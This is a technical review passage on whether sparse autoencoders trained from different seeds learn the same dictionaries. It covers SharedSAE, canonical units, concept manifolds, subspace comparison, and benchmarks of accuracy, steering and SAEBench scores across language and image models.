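In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of latents for four language models with about a billion parameters each. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, and each decoder must also reconstruct its model's activations from the other models' codes. Usually a joint vote would decide which latents fire, but that makes the models agree by construction. So half the time during training, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. When each model selected latents alone, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

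SPARC, an earlier method, had a higher correlation between models' activations than SharedSAE when the models chose latents by joint vote, but a lower one when each model chose its own. Much of SPARC's apparent agreement had depended on the joint vote. Without the vote, its explained variance also fell from 73.2% to 61.3%, and on Gemma 3 it fell from 63.1% to 25.1%. Both tests compare encoders that trained together, so they can't show whether a second SharedSAE, trained from a new seed, would learn the same latents.

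## The case for accepting several dictionaries

Most of the methods so far are meant to remove disagreement between runs. Some researchers think the disagreement reflects something real about the activations, which several dictionaries may describe equally well. They would report the variation between dictionaries instead of trying to eliminate it. This makes sense if many dictionaries are equally good, because returning the same one every time would only repeat an arbitrary choice. But if one dictionary is best and runs disagree because training misses it, better training is the remedy.

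### One useful decomposition among several

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features a model truly uses. They see feature discovery as dividing that space into categories that can be divided further. They were responding to the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let people check, for example, that it will never lie. Such a check needs a complete list, and a list that changes with the seed is unlikely to be complete.

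The 30% overlap between runs is good evidence that one run does not find every feature. It is weaker evidence that no complete list of features exists, because runs can get stuck in different local optima even when there is a single best answer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) challenges the assumption, implied by talk of "ground truth" features, that a network has one natural decomposition whatever a researcher wants to explain. It proposes explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several overlapping models suited to different aims. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adds that many incompatible explanations of one behavior can pass strict causal tests. It suggests that this may not matter if an explanation serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the behavior.

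### Dictionaries of different widths

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A single true dictionary would need all three properties. They tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test whether a smaller SAE's dictionary was complete, they added latents to it from a larger SAE, which they call stitching. If reconstruction improves, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the new latent has to replace the corresponding latents rather than be added alongside them. On GPT-2, latents whose cosine similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 latents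 had 657 of these when compared with an SAE with 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbor in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. It had to rebuild 49,152 atoms from 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four per atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. Atoms would also share parts if related concepts point in similar directions, so the result doesn't prove that "Einstein" is the wrong unit.

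These experiments concern width rather than seeds, so they bear on seeds only indirectly. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of small L1 SAEs on GPT-2, including this one, had found over 90% of latents shared between seeds. But even a training method that always gave the same dictionary at one width would give a different one at another, so agreement between seeds can't make a dictionary canonical.

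Width can also cause disagreement between seeds. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and each shape, can describe any colored shape with two active at a time, and nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one. An SAE with seven latents could keep the six basic ones and add one combination, such as "blue square". If all nine combinations are equally common, adding any one of them lowers the average number of active latents by the same amount, from 2 to 1.89. If each run adds one at random, two runs will add the same combination one time in nine.

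### Concepts with more than one dimension

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) gives a geometric reason to expect several equally good dictionaries. A concept such as temperature, color or the day of the week takes many related values. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, these values lie along curves and surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds; the days of the week, for example, form a loop. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

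An SAE can represent such a shape with a small fixed group of atoms that spans the surrounding subspace, or it can tile the shape with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. Both leave choices open, because a subspace has many possible sets of axes and a curve can be cut at many places. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found something in between, which they call dilution. The SAEs spread each shape over more latents than its dimension required, and the latents had overlapping roles. To represent calendar years, for example, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. The experiments compared architectures, not seeds, so the link to disagreement between runs is inferred from the geometry.

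For example, rotating the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.50, 0.87). Both dictionaries span the same plane, but each atom has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its rotated counterpart. If activations must be nonnegative, each dictionary also needs the negatives of its atoms, so each has four latents.

Whether the data favor one dictionary depends on how the activations are spread. If every activation lies along one of the first dictionary's four atoms, that dictionary needs only one active latent for each activation. It represents the point (1, 0) with one latent at strength 1, while the rotated dictionary needs two, at strengths 0.87 and 0.50, so sparsity favors the first dictionary. But if the activations are spread evenly around a circle, rotating the dictionary changes neither the reconstruction error nor the average sparsity, so no amount of training data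 can determine the angle.

The usual measures barely detect this rotation. A cosine of 0.87 is above both the 0.7 threshold and the 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported for their best TopK SAEs. Rotation can cause larger mismatches between atoms in subspaces with more dimensions. If two random sets of 50 perpendicular atoms span the same 50-dimensional subspace, an atom and its nearest neighbor in the other set will typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.35.

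### Whether unstable latents share subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 GPT-2 runs. They first measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable atoms occupy, using the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a matrix of atoms, this is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Atoms spread evenly over $m$ perpendicular directions have an effective rank of $m$. In sets of equal size, the unstable atoms had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for the stable ones.

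Next, they tested whether the unstable atoms of different runs occupy the same dimensions. They took the $r$ strongest directions among the unstable atoms of run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable atoms of run $s$ lies within them:

$$\frac{\|P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|_F^2}$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ holds the unstable atoms of run $s$, and $P_r^{(a)}$ projects onto the directions from run $a$. These directions described the other run's atoms nearly as well as those of run $a$. A classifier trained to pick out unstable atoms in one run worked almost as well in another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, leveled off at about 0.7. If a tenth of the atoms were unstable, labeling every atom unstable would score only about 0.18.

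Unstable atoms therefore come from a recognizable region that runs share, but the region is large. An effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of 450 dimensions would already contain 59% of a typical atom's squared length. The region may consist of many small planes and curves that each run divides differently, but these measurements can't show that.

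Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared low-dimensional region is enough to cause instability by building artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. Across runs, the 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 in the plane each reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

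Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, two directions match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other. A random direction in a plane therefore matches another about 25% of the time, and matches at least one of 20 others over 99% of the time. If each run had learned 20 atoms in the plane, nearly all would have counted as reappearing. Either many of the learned atoms pointed partly out of the plane, or each run learned very few atoms in it. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the learned groups overlapped more than random subspaces would, a weaker result than finding the same plane.

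The 20 features in the artificial data were definite directions, so the data determined a correct dictionary, which the SAE missed. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features by clustering what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The experiment therefore supports better training as much as it supports accepting several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises from a shared subspace.

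For latents in image models whose best match in a second run was weak, Li tested whether a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents could reproduce the effect of removing each one. This succeeded for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs in each setting. The result seems to challenge the subspace account, because one might expect a combination to work if the two SAEs only divided a shared region differently.

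The rotated plane shows why it can still fail. With activations spread evenly around the circle, removing a latent from the first dictionary and removing its nearest match from the second have effects that differ by a relative squared difference of 0.47. Using the best weighted combination of all four rotated latents reduces the difference to 0.32, which is still above Li's limit of 0.25, because each latent is active over its own half of the circle and fixed weights can't move the boundary. Removing all four latents would have the same effect in both dictionaries, since they cover exactly the same plane, but removing one latent from the first has no equivalent in the second.

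### What acceptance changes in practice

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. Following this advice would change how researchers run their studies as well as how they describe them.

A study would train several SAEs with different seeds, label the latents of only one, and report next to each label how often that latent recurred in the other runs. This takes more training compute but no more labeling, and readers could see which findings depend on a single run. Gerasimov and colleagues propose recurrence as a filter for SAE-based claims and as a check against meaningless results. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic interpretability scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents collapsed.

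For concepts with several dimensions, the study would compare subspaces instead of atoms. If $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit axes for two groups of atoms that each span $r$ dimensions, a simple score is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

The rotated plane scores 1. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space score $r/d$ on average. In 768 dimensions, that is 0.003 for planes but 0.59 for 450-dimensional subspaces, so a subspace score is hard to interpret without the chance level. Comparing whole dictionaries this way would be pointless, since both usually span the entire space.

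The difficult step is deciding which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that the cosine between atoms doesn't reliably show this, because atoms that tile different parts of a curve can point in different directions. They had more success with the Ising model, which comes from physics. It estimates whether each latent makes another more or less likely to fire, after accounting for all the rest. Either effect indicates a group, because latents that jointly span a subspace fire together and latents that tile a curve exclude one another. The method recovered known groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the comparison of methods used only nine latents from three concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround. The groups also need to be checked across seeds, because they may be unstable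 too.

### The case for insisting on agreement

Song and colleagues reply that a practical decomposition is much more useful when its parts are stable, because stability makes it easier to replicate results, reuse labels and trust SAEs trained on private data. They accept that a single run is fine for exploration but want researchers to measure stability before making claims about causes or safety.

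Researchers who accept several dictionaries can still address some of these problems. A laboratory can publish its SAE for others to use, and an owner of private data can publish recurrence rates with the dictionary. But an updated language model needs a new SAE, and accepting several dictionaries doesn't by itself transfer the old labels to it. A consistent dictionary saves work here, even if the consistency is only a convention.

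Nelson and colleagues go further and call identifiability a "bare minimum" for certain applications, including the search for a model's true mechanism. They argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, both cannot be correct. That follows only if the two descriptions conflict. The two dictionaries for the plane are like two map grids laid over the same town, where a street can run along one grid and diagonally across the other without either being wrong. The dictionaries would conflict if each came with a claim that its own directions are the ones the model's later layers use. Researchers can test such a claim by intervening on the model, but not by checking whether SAEs agree.

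Part of the dispute is about what the dictionary is for. Someone who needs one latent to detect a known concept can test that latent directly, and it hardly matters whether another run would have found it. Ghosh and colleagues found that single latents detected chosen concepts about as well after 5 million training tokens as after 500 million, although at 5 million hardly any individual latents on Gemma 2 2B matched between runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that supervised methods may be more reliable than SAEs when the concept is known in advance.

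A published circuit needs parts that others can find again, whether those are atoms or groups. But agreement between runs is not enough to support a claim of absence, such as that a model has no feature for deception. Paulo and Belrose found latents that appeared in only one of nine runs, which shows that a single run misses features. A method that steers every run to the same dictionary would miss the same features each time, so comparing runs would no longer reveal that they were missing.

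The two sides also disagree about whether a single atom is the right unit, but less than they seem to. Song and colleagues list subspace alignment among the broader kinds of equivalence that future work should define. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about half the latents recurred in nearly every run, and for those the atom seems a reasonable unit. For the rest, it would help to know whether the activations within a shared subspace form clumps or spread out smoothly. Clumps would favor particular atoms, which better training might find. If the activations spread out smoothly, the choice of atoms is arbitrary, and agreement between runs on one set would not be evidence about the model.

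## Whether a more consistent dictionary is more accurate or more useful

Most methods for making runs agree reconstruct activations less well, need more compute or keep fewer latents. These tradeoffs are worthwhile if dictionaries that agree are also more useful in practice or more accurate, meaning that their atoms better match directions the network uses. If a true dictionary exists and two runs each have an atom within 20 degrees of the same true feature, those atoms are within 40 degrees of each other, so their cosine similarity is at least about 0.77. Accurate dictionaries therefore have to agree, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two atoms can be close together and both far from any true feature.

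### Two benchmarks with known answers

Fel and colleagues tested dictionary accuracy on image classifiers, whose last layer has one weight vector for each class. These vectors are directions the network is known to use. The plausibility benchmark takes the highest cosine similarity between each class vector and any atom, then averages these values over all classes. The table compares TopK SAEs with archetypal SAEs, which build atoms from averages of real activations. The relaxed version lets each atom lie up to a distance of 1 from such an average.

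| Network | Atoms | TopK | Archetypal | Relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet | 512 | 0.230 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| ResNet | 32,000 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 512 | 0.132 | 0.208 | 0.150 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

The archetypal SAEs did better in almost every comparison, often by a wide margin. The exceptions were small dictionaries on ConvNeXt, where the relaxed version did worse than TopK.

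The starting point of the archetypal atoms could explain much of their lead. They start at averages of similar activations, and in a classifier's last layers, activations for images of one class tend to cluster in the direction of that class's vector. The averages might therefore score well before any training. One could test this by scoring the untrained averages or by training a TopK SAE that starts from them, but the benchmark includes neither control.

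The ResNet scores also look too high for a small dictionary. With 1,000 classes and 512 atoms, many classes have to share an atom, yet the average cosine was already about 0.6. A direction common to all the class vectors could produce this, because an atom that contained it would resemble every class vector. That direction need not carry any information about the classes, since adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no prediction.

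The other benchmark, soft identifiability, uses collages of four different objects, such as gems or flowers, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries with as many atoms as there were objects in the set. For each object, they chose the latent and activation threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2, average accuracy over 12 sets of objects was 0.948 for the archetypal SAE, 0.945 for the relaxed version and 0.814 for TopK.

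An accuracy of 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds, because most objects are absent from any one image. If all $n$ objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is correct with probability

$$1 - \frac{4}{n}$$

This floor is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20, and a method can always reach it by setting the threshold above every activation. Fel and colleagues give only the range of $n$, but convex NMF, the older method that also builds its atoms from the data, averaged 0.765, which is probably close to the floor. If the floor is 0.765, TopK covered about a fifth of the distance from it to a perfect score, and the archetypal SAE covered almost four-fifths. The gap between them is then larger than it appears from the raw scores.

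In Fel and colleagues' main comparison on DINOv2, convex NMF's runs agreed with each other slightly more than the relaxed archetypal SAE's did, but convex NMF was the least accurate of the 12 methods on this benchmark. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, and something else must explain why the archetypal SAEs did so well. The benchmark also uses only the latents' activations, so it tests whether a latent detects an object, not whether its atom points in the right direction.

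### An error that every run shares

Runs that share a wrong setting can all learn the same wrong dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. Jedryszek and Crook cite this work as evidence that an SAE's features are highly sensitive to L0.

Suppose there are two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when present. The first occurs alone in 45% of inputs, the second occurs alone in 10%, and both occur in the other 45%. A TopK SAE with two latents and $k = 1$ can use only one latent on each input. If its atoms are the true features, it misses one feature whenever both are present, which leaves 31% of the activations' total squared length unexplained.

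The SAE can do much better by keeping the first atom and turning the second one 42 degrees toward it. The second latent then handles the inputs with both features, and the unexplained part falls to 3%. This is the best solution, so every run that trains well will reach it. These runs will all learn the same dictionary, although its second atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.75 with the feature it should represent.

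Training with more seeds wouldn't expose this error. Measuring reconstruction wouldn't either, because at $k=1$ the wrong dictionary reconstructs the inputs better than the true one does. With $k=2$, the true atoms could reconstruct every input. Researchers who choose $k$ only by agreement between runs could therefore settle on a value that is too small. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues got their best agreement at the smallest $k$ they tried.

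### Stable latents in trained and random networks

Agreement between runs depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, so SAE training doesn't produce stable latents from just any activations.

Automatic explanation scores, which measure how well a latent's description predicts where it fires, could still be high on the random network. This is probably because a random network also receives real text, so a latent can respond to a particular word and be easy to describe.

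The random-network control is informative only when runs start independently. Methods that share a starting point across runs or penalize disagreement between them need their own random-network test, because their runs might agree even when the network has learned nothing.

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much the stable latents of a normal GPT-2 contribute. They set a random group of stable latents to zero and, separately, a group of unstable latents four times as large. The unstable group was larger because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. By these averages, the unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing it still changed explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable group did far more damage to both.

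Some of this difference reflects size, since stable latents more often have very large activations. Gerasimov and colleagues also rescaled each reconstruction to its original length, which corrects for the total length but not for which directions are missing. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that, given one stable and one unstable latent, their contributions to reconstruction identified the stable one 80% of the time. The reason may simply be that nearly every training run finds the directions that reduce the loss most. If so, a stable latent is likely to matter for reconstruction, but it could still be a blend of two features, as in the example with $k=1$.

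Stable latents were also easier to explain. Perfect explanation scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

### Steering with fewer latents

The largest practical gain reported for any of these methods is in steering, where a latent's atom is added to the activations while the model generates text. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live latents from an ordinary TopK SAE and 300 from one trained with an L2 weight penalty. They steered Pythia-70M with each latent that had a valid explanation, on three prompts each, and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the text had moved toward the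 expected concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had a valid explanation, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalized SAE did. If the other 115 count as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate drops to 8.0%, and its difference from the ordinary SAE's 6.3% could be due to chance. This is a worst case, since nobody tried steering with those latents. The ordinary SAE also had nearly ten times as many live latents. If the samples are representative, steering once with every explained latent would succeed about 1,040 times with the ordinary SAE and about 140 times with the penalized one.

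Jedryszek and Crook attribute the higher rate to the penalty pruning weak or redundant latents. They did not check whether the latents that recur across seeds steer better than the penalized SAE's other latents, so the gain supports using a smaller dictionary but doesn't show that consistency improves steering.

### Benchmark scores

SAEBench, a standard set of tests, evaluates SAEs more broadly. Sparse probing measures how well latents identify a concept. Spurious-correlation removal starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession. Researchers set the latents for gender to zero and test whether the classifier improves on balanced data. Targeted perturbation measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact. Nelson and colleagues ran these tests on Pythia-160M with the four SAEs from their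 work on identifiability. The SAEs are listed here from most to least agreement between runs. Lower is better for next-token loss, and higher is better for the rest.

| SAE | Agreement | Next-token loss | Sparse probing | Spurious correlation | Targeted perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| TopK | 0.813 | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
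| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

AbsTopK had the highest agreement between runs but did worse than plain TopK on every test. The two SAEs with the least agreement had the lowest next-token losses, which follow reconstruction error almost exactly. Nelson and colleagues note that the spurious-correlation test may favor TopK, since zero clearly means "absent" only when activations can't be negative. The table covers only four SAEs and gives no spread across seeds, so it can't establish that agreement hurts, but it shows no sign that agreement helps.

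Gerasimov and colleagues built a pooled SAE from latents that recur across runs, with mixed results on GPT-2. Sparse probing rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and the average explanation score from 0.818 to 0.850. Two measures of concept removal fell, spurious-correlation removal from 0.269 to 0.258 and targeted perturbation from 0.107 to 0.090. Filtering alone could account for the better explanations, because the pool favors stable latents, which are easier to explain. Recurrence was at least a useful filter here for probing and explanation.

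Aligned training, which ties each encoder row to its atom, improved spurious-correlation removal at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma 2 2B, Brzozowski and Chung found that ordinary training did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, above which aligned training led by a margin that grew with L0. They suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be selective, but this doesn't fit the result, because a higher L0 makes an SAE less selective. Aligned training also improves reconstruction and reduces dead latents, and either effect could explain the gains without greater agreement between runs.

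Some of these tests barely distinguish trained atoms from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on sparse probing. On RAVEL, a test of causal editing, SAEs with completely random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62. When the atoms could move slightly from their random starting positions, the SAEs matched or beat fully trained ones. A method that makes runs agree could therefore keep its benchmark scores even if the shared atoms reflected little about the model.

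### Whether agreement predicts what a latent does

As of December 2026, no study appears to have directly tested whether latents that recur across runs perform better on practical tasks than similar latents that don't. The closest test is Li's comparison of the effects of removing a latent and, separately, removing its match in another run. In image models, no pair passed unless the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the atoms and the encoder rows. Of the pairs that met this condition, between 59% and 89% passed, depending on the model, layer and width.

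High agreement therefore makes two latents much more likely to have the same effect, but does not guarantee it. Latents whose removal had the same effect in all five runs also usually explained more variance than random groups of the same size. Li wanted to test whether such latents get the same label in every run, which would matter for reusing labels, but too few of them could be labeled from the image annotations.

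Some conclusions may not depend on which atoms an SAE learns. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several neural networks that solve physics equations. Matched atoms from different SAE seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. The study's measure of causal localization was still stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained from new seeds. Comparing that measure across SAE seeds would test more directly whether it needs a consistent dictionary.

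*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a good dictionary without mentioning agreement between runs. It derives five requirements from the goal of explaining a model's behavior: each latent should represent one concept, no two should duplicate each other, together they should cover all the concepts, none should be dead, and few should be active at once. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that supplied the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

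That finding makes it harder to treat recurrence across runs as a sign of quality. The latents that fire most often are the most consistent between runs, and they probably include many of the dominant ones that Zhang and Wang found hard to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable latents can still be easier to explain on average, because only a few latents are dominant.

A direct test could compare pairs of latents in one SAE that fire equally often and contribute equally to reconstruction, but recur in other runs at different rates. If the latents that recur more often were better at detecting known concepts or steering the model, recurrence would predict usefulness beyond what can be measured in a single run. A comparison of training methods would also need to match the number of live latents, L0 and reconstruction error.
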